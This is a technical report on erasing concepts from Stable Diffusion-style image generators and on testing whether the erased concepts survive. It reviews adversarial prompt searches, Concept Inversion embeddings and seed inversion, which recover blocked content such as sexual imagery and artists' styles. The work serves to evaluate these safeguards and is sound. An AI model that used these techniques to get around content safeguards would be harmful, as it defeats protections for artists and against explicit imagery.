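# Testing whether an erased concept is still present in an image-generating model

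## How a concept is erased from an image generator, and how the result is usually checked

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen thing, such as churches, golf balls or the style of Van Gogh. It is a form of machine unlearning, which aims to make trained models lose something they have learned. Most of the research is on text-to-image diffusion models, particularly Stable Diffusion. These models turn a written prompt into a picture. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

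Concept erasure is meant to stop image generators from imitating living artists and producing sexual content. Developers can instead filter the training data and train again, but this took about 150,000 hours of processor time for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the new model still produced roughly half as many explicit images as the old one on the same prompts. They can also filter the output, but a user who has the code can delete the filter. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reported the retraining figures and proposed editing the weights of the finished model. They argued that even a user who holds the weights could not get around such an edit. Whether they are right depends on what the edit does inside the model.

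### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An encoder network $\mathcal{E}$ compresses a picture $x$ into a smaller array of numbers called a latent, $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder turns latents back into pixels. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder divides height and width by eight and keeps four numbers at each position, so a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, becomes a latent of 16,384 numbers.

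During training, random noise spoils the latent to a varying degree. At step $t$ the spoiled latent is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is an array of random numbers from a bell curve and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 (a clean latent) to nearly 0 (pure noise) as $t$ rises. A network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the spoiled latent, the step number and an encoded caption $c$, and has to predict the noise. The training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

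$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

The network has to learn what churches look like to separate noise from a picture of a church well, even though nothing in this loss refers to churches. It learns this across all its layers.

The caption influences the image through cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns the words into vectors, and each cross-attention layer multiplies these vectors by one matrix, $W_K$, to get "keys" and by another, $W_V$, to get "values". Each position in the image has a "query", and the more closely the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value is added at that position. The word "church" affects the image through $W_K$ and $W_V$, so those matrices are an obvious place to intervene.

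Generation runs the process backwards, starting from a seed latent $z_T$ that consists of nothing but noise. A common procedure is DDIM, which Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. Each step first estimates the clean latent by subtracting the predicted noise, $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, and rescaling what is left:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon\right)$$

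It then puts back slightly less noise than before:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

For example, suppose one number in the latent is 1, its predicted noise is 0.5, and $\bar\alpha$ goes from 0.36 to 0.64 (a far bigger jump than real samplers make). The estimated clean value is $(1 - 0.8 \times 0.5)/0.6 = 1$, and the next value is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$. After perhaps fifty steps, the decoder turns the result into a picture. Song and colleagues also allow for fresh noise at every step. Without it, the procedure is deterministic, so the same seed latent and prompt always give the same picture.

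### Classifier-free guidance

In practice, generators exaggerate the effect of the prompt. An older technique, classifier guidance, did this using the gradient of a separately trained classifier. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) obtained a similar effect with the diffusion model alone. According to *Generative Models* (2026), the developers of GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted their method.

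It works by training one network for two jobs. For a random share of the training examples (10 per cent in later versions of Stable Diffusion 1) the caption is blank, so the network also learns to predict noise with no text to go on. Each generation step then calls the network twice and combines the unconditional and the conditional prediction:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

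The bracket is the direction that the prompt adds, and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $s = 1$ the result is the ordinary conditional prediction, and above 1 it overshoots. Suppose that for one number in the latent the unconditional prediction is 0.2 and the conditional one 0.5. At a scale of 7.5, the value in CompVis' example code, the combined prediction is $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$. (Ho and Salimans write the strength as $w = s - 1$, so this would be 6.5 in their notation.)

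### What the erasure methods change

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, turns this arithmetic around. It starts from a statement about probabilities. With $\theta^*$ for the weights of the original model and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure, an image $x$ should become less likely the more readily the original model would connect it with the concept $c$:

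$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Bayes' rule and the link between probabilities and noise predictions turn this into a training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \eta\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big]$$

In the example above, with $\eta = 1$, the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. Guidance then magnifies the change. If the unconditional prediction is still 0.2, the combined value becomes $0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.1 - 0.2) = -2.05$, where the original model gave 2.45. The prompt "church" now pushes the picture away from churches. A thousand updates are enough, and training needs no photographs. The model being edited makes its own half-finished images from the concept's name, and a frozen copy of the original supplies the two predictions.

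The first formula covers every image the model might make, whatever the prompt, but the second fixes only the prediction the model makes when given the concept's name. A model could therefore satisfy the second formula while its unconditional prediction still occasionally led to images of churches. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between avoidance (steering away from a concept the model can still draw) and removal (making the concept itself unlikely).

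ESD comes in two versions that train different weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and it erases Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt contains his name. ESD-u trains the rest of the denoising network and has a broader effect, also removing traces of Van Gogh from other painters' styles. Gandikota and colleagues chose this split after comparing two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt with the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to each other, helped form the car in both. ESD-x therefore leaves much of the network that draws the object unchanged. In either version, stronger erasure does more damage to other concepts. For sexual content, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share erased from 83 to 92 per cent, but accuracy on ten classes of ordinary objects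 fell by 34 per cent instead of 7.

UCE, the method of *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), does without a training run. It replaces $W_K$ and $W_V$ with new matrices that an exact formula gives directly. In the version that *Empty SPACE* (2026) sets out, the new matrix $W$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i}\lVert W c_i - W^{o} c_i^{*}\rVert^2 + \sum_{j}\lVert W c_j - W^{o} c_j\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W - W^{o}\rVert^2$$

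where $W^{o}$ is the old matrix. The first term makes the text vector of an erased concept $c_i$ behave like that of a harmless guide concept $c_i^{*}$, which may be an empty phrase. The second protects a list of other concepts, and the third keeps the whole matrix close to the old one. All other weights stay exactly as they were, so UCE changes what the word "church" sends into the image and nothing about how the rest of the network responds to a half-formed steeple.

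RECE builds on the same kind of closed-form edit. After each edit, it computes which text vectors would still regenerate the concept and edits the model again to erase those too, while trying to limit the effect on unrelated concepts.

Gradient ascent is the crudest method. It runs ordinary training on images of the concept, but with the sign of the loss reversed. This makes the network worse at predicting the noise in those images, and so less likely to generate the concept. Lu and colleagues used 500 images per concept and at most 60 updates, because longer runs damage the model as a whole.

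The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to generate the concept better, which gives weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. It then moves the original weights $\theta^*$ in the opposite direction: $\theta = \theta^* - k(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta^*)$. Lu and colleagues set $k$ to 1.75. Neither this method nor gradient ascent specifically targets how the text prompt influences the image.

STEREO first searches for adversarial prompts, meaning inputs that still bring the concept back, and then fine-tunes the model against them with a loss that combines noise predictions for different prompts. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) group AdvUnlearn, which has a similar purpose, with RECE and STEREO as a second generation of methods. Developers designed these methods to withstand text-based attacks, which use adversarial prompts and text vectors, after such attacks had defeated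 the first generation.

### The usual check

Researchers usually check an erasure by prompting the model with the concept's name and examining the images it generates. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with one class of object erased, and generated 500 images per class from the prompt "an image of a" followed by the class name. They then used a detector, the standard image classifier ResNet-50, to count the images whose most likely label was the erased class. On average, the share fell from 78.2 per cent in the original models to 12.6 per cent in the erased ones, and for French horns it fell from 99.6 to 0.4 per cent.

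The second common measure is the CLIP score. CLIP is a separate model that maps pictures and phrases into the same space of vectors, and the score measures how close a picture is to a phrase such as "a picture of a garbage truck". Lu and colleagues used both measures to test seven methods on ten objects and three art styles, and the detector's figures cover the objects. Images from the unedited model score about 78 per cent with the detector and 30.2 with CLIP.

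| Method | Detector finds the erased concept (%) | CLIP score for the erased concept | Accuracy on unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 22.4 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 21.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.1 | 71.3 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 23.1 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 20.9 | 70.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 24.3 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 19.6 | 52.8 |

All seven methods succeed by the detector's count, with less than five points between the best and the worst. UCE and gradient ascent get nearly the same score, even though UCE rewrites two kinds of matrix and gradient ascent degrades the network's handling of the images themselves, so we can learn little from the score about what changed inside the model. The last column is more informative because it shows that gradient ascent and STEREO do far more damage than the other methods to concepts they were not meant to erase.

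The two measures also give conflicting results. Gradient ascent has the second-lowest detection rate but the highest CLIP score, perhaps because its images show something close to the erased concept that the detector labels differently.

Detectors also have failings. In the test by Gandikota and colleagues, ResNet-50 recognised only 15.6 per cent of the original model's cassette players, so a fall to 0.6 per cent is weak evidence of erasure. For churches, the rate fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 per cent, because the erased model stopped drawing crosses but still drew the buildings. Rates from different papers are also not directly comparable. Gandikota and colleagues reported an average rate of 12.6 per cent for ESD-u, while Lu and colleagues reported 1.0 per cent on nine of the same ten classes, using a different number of updates, a different learning rate and a differently trained detector.

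Art styles are even harder to score. Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, and pictures made after erasure with ESD-x averaged 1.12. Lu and colleagues used CLIP similarity instead of an artist classifier, so for styles the "detector" and the CLIP score are largely the same measure.

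Even if the detector is perfect and the rate is zero, the model may still be able to draw the concept. If it answers the prompt "church" with a picture of a meadow, that is equally consistent with the model having lost churches and with the word no longer prompting it to draw them. Lu and colleagues explain why such a picture is often read as a sign of loss. A diffusion model given a random string of letters also returns a coherent picture instead of noise, so a coherent but unrelated picture looks like the response to a meaningless word. The model responds this way because it has learned to move any noisy latent towards something plausible, and part of its training used no captions. But a model that draws something unrelated for a nonsense string can still draw churches when prompted with words it has learned. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) distinguishes between eliminating a capacity and suppressing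 it under certain conditions.

To tell these apart, a researcher has to test for the concept without using its name. Such a test is called a probe, and the share of its images in which a detector finds the concept is the recovery rate, which papers also call classification accuracy, attack success rate or concept reproduction rate. But every such probe also gives the model some information. A tester may supply a word vector fitted to photographs of churches, a seed latent computed from one such photograph, or a picture with half the church already in place. If a church then appears, it may have come from residual knowledge in the erased model or from the probe itself. Xiang and colleagues found that an unconstrained search for a seed latent can make even an untrained network with random weights reproduce a target picture. A high recovery rate is therefore evidence about the erased model only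 to the extent that the same probe fails on a model that cannot contain the concept.

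## 2023 to 2024: searching for words that bring the concept back

The first probes all worked through the text prompt. They ranged from ordinary descriptions, which give the model little information about the erased concept, to word vectors fitted to photographs of it.

### Describing the concept in other words

The simplest test is to prompt for the concept without naming it. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. They erased each concept, then prompted the model in up to five ways. Two kinds of prompt contained the name, either alone or run together with another word (as in "cutecat"). The others used synonyms, short descriptions or long descriptions, which ChatGPT wrote and people checked. For example, one prompt described a dog as a playful companion with a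 wagging tail. Wei and colleagues generated 30 images per prompt and ran a classifier on them.

The published figures are the share of images without the concept, which the table below converts to recovery rates for objects. The table covers the original model and the three methods that clearly reduced this rate. One of them, MACE, changes the cross-attention weights so that the concept's name leads to an unrelated concept.

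| Prompt | Original model (%) | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | MACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| Name joined to another word | 76.1 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| Synonym or nickname | 59.1 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 |
| Short description | 70.7 | 32.4 | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| Long description | 76.8 | 38.3 | 26.2 | 29.5 |

MACE appears to erase an object almost perfectly when the prompt names it. When the prompt uses a long description instead, the object appears in 29.5 per cent of MACE's images, which is 38 per cent of the original model's rate on the same descriptions. With ESD, the object appears at half the original model's rate.

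The original model's column matters because some descriptions never worked in the first place. From a short description, the original model draws the right celebrity in only 4 per cent of images, so every erasure method gets a good score there whatever it did to the weights. The same baseline makes art styles look worse than the raw figures suggest. For MACE, the rate for styles is 3.6 per cent by name and 6.9 per cent with a long description, both of them low. But the original model's rates are 67.8 and 10.9 per cent, so MACE removes almost all of the response to the name and little more than a third of the response to the description. (At rates this low, the classifier's own mistakes could account for some of the images.)

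A description gives the model some information about the erased concept. A model that had lost the concept of a dog but could still draw fur, tails and playful postures might combine them into an animal that the classifier labels a dog. This is less of a worry when the prompt contains only the name and an adjective or two.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested prompts of that kind. They combined 79 objects with an optional size, colour and material, with three choices for each, so the prompts ranged from "car" to "small red wooden car". This gave 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total, and they generated four images for each prompt. They tested six erasure methods, using CLIP and three models that answer questions about images to check whether the object appeared. For each method, the results from these four models were within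 about three points of each other.

CLIP detected the object in 92.7 per cent of the unedited model's images. After erasure, it still detected the object in 23.1 per cent (RECE) to 34.4 per cent (SPM, which erases with a small add-on module) of images, and in 24.7 per cent even with AdvUnlearn. The rate rose as prompts moved further from the erased phrase. In one example, all the methods suppressed "a bird", but the models still drew a red bird. The edits seem to work best on the erased phrase and close variants of it. Even when Saha and colleagues erased the full set of couch phrases at once, couches still appeared, though erasing the phrases one after another worked better.

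They also erased eleven broad categories and then prompted for members of each. After they erased "vehicle", prompts for vehicles such as cars and bicycles still produced vehicles in 91.6 to 95.4 per cent of images, compared with 95.7 per cent before. In seven of the eleven categories, every method left the rate above 80 per cent. The lowest rates were for kitchen and indoor objects, at 57 to 66 per cent.

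It is debatable whether this counts as failed erasure. The edit started from the word "vehicle", and "car" is a separate word with its own text vector, so a developer who wants to remove cars can be expected to name them. But the result leaves little doubt that the model still has knowledge of the erased concept, because the prompt "a car" adds nothing that the model did not learn in its original training.

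### Searching the vocabulary

People can think of only a limited number of rewordings. In the autumn of 2023, three groups published programs that search for them automatically. These programs combine tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the text encoder's vocabulary, and the results often read as nonsense.

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, used the least information, because their search needs only a text encoder and not the erased model. It averages the difference between the encodings of paired prompts, one with the concept and one without, then looks for tokens that shift an ordinary prompt in the same direction. For most of the erasure methods they tested, the new prompts raised the success rate for inappropriate images by more than 30 per cent. Because the search is not tuned to the erased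 model, the prompts must rely on associations that the original model already had and the edit missed.

*Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the original model a noisy latent and a prompt for the concept, then searches for tokens that make the erased model predict the same noise. About half of the benchmark prompts that the safety mechanisms had handled correctly could be altered in this way to get past them.

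The third program, UnlearnDiffAtk, guides its search with a picture of the concept instead of the original model. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that a diffusion model can also classify images. Given a photograph of a church with added noise, the model can predict that noise under several captions, and the caption with the smallest error is in effect its label for the photograph. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for the tokens that minimize the erased model's error on such a picture, and places them in front of an ordinary prompt that still contains the concept's name. During generation, the model receives only text.

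For each object, Zhang and colleagues took 50 prompts and counted how many led to an image in which ResNet-50 recognised the object. The count includes prompts that worked without any added tokens, so the search's effect is the rise above that starting rate. With ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk raised the rate from 14 to 60 per cent for churches, from 4 to 54 for parachutes, from 2 to 36 for tench (a freshwater fish) and from 2 to 24 for garbage trucks. Prompting4Debugging reached between 20 and 56 per cent on the same objects. With UCE, UnlearnDiffAtk reached 94 per cent for Van Gogh's style, but the rate was already 62 per cent without a search. That rise of 32 percentage points is smaller than the 46-point rise for churches with ESD.

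Zhang and colleagues also compared optimised tokens with random ones. On a benchmark of sexual content, with ESD, the original prompts succeeded in 20.4 per cent of cases, prompts with random tokens in 57.8 per cent and prompts with optimised tokens in 76.1 per cent. Repetition may explain part of the rise from 20.4 to 57.8 per cent, since the random test allowed as many tries as the optimised search had steps. Random tokens contain no information about the concept, so they probably work for the same reason that "red" works for "bird", by moving the encoded prompt away from the phrasings that the edit covers.

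The choice of guiding picture also seems to matter little. When the picture came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of version 1.4, on which the erased model was based, the rate for churches stayed at 60 per cent and the rate for Van Gogh's style went from 32 to 34 per cent. If the search were copying in the details of one particular picture, the rates would probably have changed more.

### Concept Inversion: fitting a new word to pictures

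Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, no longer limited the search to real words. They suspected that erasure methods act as input filters, so that an edited model stops responding to the concept's old name but would still draw the concept if given some other input. Their method, Concept Inversion, searches for such an input.

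It builds on textual inversion, a technique for personalising image generators. The tester collects some pictures of the concept (Pham and colleagues used 30 for an object and six for an art style) and adds an invented word $c_*$ to the vocabulary. This word has a vector $v$, called its embedding, which the tester can adjust freely. The tester then adds noise to the encoded pictures, has the erased model predict the noise with the invented word in the caption, and changes $v$ to reduce the error:

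$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_*)\rVert^2\right]$$

This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, but the weights $\theta$ stay frozen and only $v$ changes. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $v$ has 768 numbers, while the denoising network has roughly 860 million weights. Afterwards the tester prompts the erased model with the invented word and, as usual, counts how many images show the concept.

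Pham and colleagues tested all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. The table gives the methods' average rates for ten objects. The original model scores 77.9 per cent on these objects when prompted with their names.

| Method | How it erases | By name (%) | Concept Inversion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | Trains the layers outside cross-attention | 0.2 | 60.1 |
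| UCE | Computes new cross-attention matrices | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Ablating Concepts | Trains the name to lead to a substitute | 0.04 | 45.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | Trains down the attention given to the name | 3.9 | 44.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | Trains on substitute images while protecting other knowledge | 10.6 | 40.3 |
| Negative Prompt | Changes only the guidance | 28.6 | 76.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Changes only the guidance | 23.0 | 79.5 |

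Across the seven methods, the average rises from 9.9 to 57.9 per cent.

Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion are useful for comparison because they leave the weights untouched, so the model still contains the concept. Negative Prompt replaces the unconditional prediction in classifier-free guidance with the prediction for the unwanted concept, and Safe Latent Diffusion is a more elaborate version of the same idea. Against both, Concept Inversion brings the concept back about as often as its name does in the original model. With the five methods that change weights, it reaches only 40 to 60 per cent, so those edits may have destroyed something. The comparison is not entirely fair, because plain textual inversion failed against the two guidance methods and Pham and colleagues had to adapt the objective. For Negative Prompt, the new target was the guided prediction that the same weights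 give for the concept's real name, which helps the search more directly than photographs do.

The rates behind these averages also vary widely between objects. Concept Inversion raised the rate for churches from 0.8 to 87.4 per cent with ESD and from 10.0 to 82.2 per cent with UCE. For golf balls, the rate reached only 28.6 per cent with ESD and 18.6 per cent with UCE, compared with 96.2 per cent for the original model. Forget-Me-Not was most resistant on chain saws, churches and springer spaniels, but the models with those objects erased had also become poor at drawing unrelated things.

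For art styles, Pham and colleagues had 50 people rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image shared the style of five real works. Images from the erased models averaged 1.31 when the style was prompted by name and 3.85 after Concept Inversion, which is higher than the rating for the original model's imitations.

### Whether the embedding brings the concept with it

Textual inversion was invented to make a model draw things it has no word for, such as a user's own toy. A church that appears after Concept Inversion may therefore have come from the 30 photographs, even if the vector does not store a picture of a church. An erased model can presumably still draw stone walls, towers and pointed windows, and a vector fitted to photographs of churches might make it combine these in roughly the right arrangement.

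Two results fit this suspicion. With ESD, the fitted word produces recognisable churches more often than the real name does in the original model (87.4 against 79.6 per cent), and the fitted styles look more like the artists' work than the original model's imitations do. In both cases the embedding adds something the name did not, even if only a more typical view of the subject.

Pham and colleagues anticipated the objection and tried textual inversion on things a model had not learned. In the 2023 version of the paper, they report searching LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images, for four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times, Gwen Stacy rarely and Spiderman 2099 not at all. Textual inversion on Stable Diffusion worked much worse for the last two. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, one without any zeros, and found that textual inversion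 produced worse zeros from that model.

These experiments support the view that an embedding depends heavily on what the model already holds. But they show that textual inversion works worse on missing concepts, which is a weaker claim than that it fails. Pham and colleagues present the outcomes as sample images, without a rate that one could subtract from ESD's 60.1 per cent. A particular character's costume is also harder to put together from familiar parts than a church is. (Tests on an untrained network, by Xiang and colleagues, came only in 2026.)

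They also found that embeddings fitted on models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased produced the style in the original Stable Diffusion. They take this as a sign that the erased model still responds to the same vectors as before and has only stopped responding to the name. The result shows that the embeddings are not specific to the erased model, but it does not settle where the style came from, because a vector that encoded a description of Van Gogh's brushwork would also work in both models.

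The objection applies much less to real words. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 49,000 tokens, so choosing one token conveys less than 16 bits of information, and choosing five conveys less than 80. A free vector of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold more than 12,000 bits. Much of that capacity may be useless in practice, but a fitting procedure can use whatever part of it works. The vectors of real tokens were fixed before anyone collected photographs for the test, so if a few of them bring back a detailed church, nearly all of the detail must have come from the model's weights.

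Real words, however, are harder to search than continuous vectors. Chin and colleagues point out that the vectors offer a larger search space, and a program can adjust them smoothly, while it has to jump from one token to the next. A failed search through the vocabulary is therefore weaker evidence than a failed search through the vectors that the concept is gone.

Lu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same erased models. These are their recovery rates for objects:

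| Method | Textual inversion (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 26.8 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 21.0 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 7.2 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 16.6 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Task vector | 6.2 | 10.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 |

Textual inversion reveals differences between erasure methods that look alike when the model is prompted with the concept's name, and these differences largely follow what each method changes. The concept returns most often with the three methods that edit only the cross-attention layers. It returns about half as often with ESD-u, which trains the rest of the network, and almost never with methods that do not specifically target the text. STEREO's low rate is harder to interpret because it was trained against adversarial prompts, which are similar to this test.

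The spread across the seven models also counts against the objection. If the fitted vector supplied most of the concept itself, it should bring back churches and parachutes in all of them, but it almost never does in the model erased with gradient ascent. General damage does not explain this, since that model can still draw unrelated objects about half the time. However, gradient ascent is not a proper negative control, because it deliberately increases the prediction errors that textual inversion tries to reduce. A model that had never seen a church might be easier to steer towards one.

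As with the rates by name, the results differ between papers. ESD-u scores 60.1 per cent in Pham and colleagues' experiments and 31.8 per cent in Lu and colleagues', although Lu and colleagues fitted each embedding to 100 pictures instead of 30.

On models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered more than textual inversion did, even though it can use only real tokens. For gradient ascent the gap was about six points, well beyond the reported standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.5. One reason may be that UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the rest of the prompt and can change several tokens, while textual inversion fits a single vector. A prompt may therefore still bring the concept back even when the rate under textual inversion is only 0.6 per cent.

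## 2024 to 2025: finding a starting noise that reproduces an image of the concept

A diffusion model generates an image from a prompt and a seed latent. Probes that search for words vary the prompt and use random seeds. In 2024, researchers began searching for the seed instead. They took an image of the erased concept and worked backwards to a seed from which the edited model would reproduce it. If such a seed exists for an image of a church and looks like ordinary noise, then an edit that blocks the word "church" has not removed churches from the images the model can generate.

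*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) set the criterion that an erased model should have no likely seed that produces a good picture of the concept. How much we can conclude when a model fails this test depends on how we find the seed.

### Running the generator backwards

The basic technique, DDIM inversion, undoes the generation steps one at a time. A generation step computes $z_{t-1}$ from $z_t$. Solving the same equation for $z_t$ gives

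$$z_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\left(z_{t-1} - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon\right) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon, \qquad \hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

The trouble is that $z_t$ appears on both sides. The network needs $z_t$ to predict the noise, and $z_t$ is the unknown. DDIM inversion therefore uses the latent it already has:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \approx \epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t,c)$$

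The tester encodes the picture as $z_0$, computes $z_1$ with this substitute, then $z_2$ from $z_1$, and so on up to the seed $z_T$.

In the earlier example, a generation step with a predicted noise of 0.5 changed a latent value from 1 to 1.1. Reversing the step with the same 0.5 returns exactly 1. But the network now receives 1.1 instead of 1 and might predict 0.4, which gives $0.75 \times (1.1 - 0.6 \times 0.4) + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.965$. The next step starts from 0.965, so its own error is added to this one.

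Smaller steps help, because neighbouring latents are then more alike. Song and colleagues inverted and regenerated small photographs that their model had not trained on. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the mean squared error fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000. However, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found that the approximation is poor in the first few steps, when the latent is still nearly free of noise, even with 1,000 steps in total.

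Newer methods refine their estimate of $z_t$ by feeding it back into the network, getting a better noise prediction, and recomputing $z_t$, repeating this several times before moving to the next step. Rusanovsky and colleagues used ReNoise, which does this and also adjusts the predicted noise so that its statistics are closer to those of true random noise.

Zeng and colleagues tested these methods on pictures whose true seeds they knew. On a model of churches, ReNoise cut the reconstruction error of plain DDIM inversion by a factor of about 100, but the error in the seed only fell from 0.71 to 0.38. On a model of faces, ReNoise's seeds were further from the true ones than plain inversion's were, and the outline of the person's head was visible in them. These were small models without text prompts, so the figures may not hold for Stable Diffusion. But they show that a seed can reproduce a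 picture almost perfectly without being the noise the picture came from, and can contain a trace of the picture.

A seed could easily hold such a trace, because it has as many numbers as the picture's clean latent and about twenty times as many as the word vector in Concept Inversion.

### Nine erasure methods and the seeds that get past them

Rusanovsky and colleagues tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Six appeared earlier in this report (ESD, UCE, SPM, Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts and AdvUnlearn), and the other three, EraseDiff, SalUn and Scissorhands, also fine-tune the weights. The concepts were churches, garbage trucks, parachutes, tench, Van Gogh's style and sexual content, though they didn't test every method on all six. For each picture, they computed a starting noise with the erased model, using the picture's caption as the prompt, and then had the same model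 generate a picture from that noise.

They measured how closely the two pictures matched using PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), a scale in decibels on which an increase of 10 dB means the squared error is ten times smaller. They treated 25 dB as high quality, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6 per cent of the brightness range.

To measure how likely a seed is, they used the fact that generation normally starts from independent draws from a standard bell curve. For a seed with $k = 16{,}384$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood is

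$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i^2$$

Random seeds average about 23,250 on this measure, with a standard deviation of about 91. A lower value means a more likely seed, but not a better one. A seed of all zeros has the lowest value possible, about 15,000, and produces a poor picture because the model never trained on anything like it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore looked at the distance from typical noise, and compared it with the distance for a reference set of everyday photographs from the COCO collection:

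$$d(E,R) = \frac{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(E),\,\text{NLL}(\text{noise})\big)}{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(R),\,\text{NLL}(\text{noise})\big)}$$

$E$ stands for the seeds of the erased concept and $R$ for those of the reference photographs. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how much one set of values must be shifted to turn it into the other. A ratio near 1 means the concept's seeds are about as unusual as those of ordinary photographs. A successful erasure should give a high ratio.

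The supplement to the conference version, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025), gives numerical results for each method. The table below shows their range across the erased models, with the original model for comparison.

| Concept | PSNR, original (dB) | PSNR, erased (dB) | Detected, original (%) | Detected, erased (%) | Ratio $d$, original | Ratio $d$, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.71 | 28.71–28.76 | 96 | 96 | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
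| Garbage truck | 28.97 | 28.93–29.01 | 82 | 80–86 | 1.98 | 1.05–1.94 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.29–32.50 | 96 | 94–98 | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.40–31.41 | 78 | 76–78 | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |
| Van Gogh | 27.61 | 27.17–27.60 | 88 | 88 | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |

Every erased model reproduced the pictures well, and the starting noise it needed was about as likely as the noise the original model needed. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the methods did not truly erase the concepts.

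The erased models' PSNR also differs from the original model's by less than half a decibel, and by at most 0.05 decibels for churches. Textual inversion, by contrast, gave very different recovery rates for different erasure methods. Either none of the nine methods affected the model's ability to draw churches, or this test hardly responds to what they changed. The differences between concepts suggest the second. Rusanovsky and colleagues note that PSNR is lower for pictures with fine texture, such as bricks and brushstrokes, and higher for smooth ones, which suggests that it mostly measures how hard a picture is to copy.

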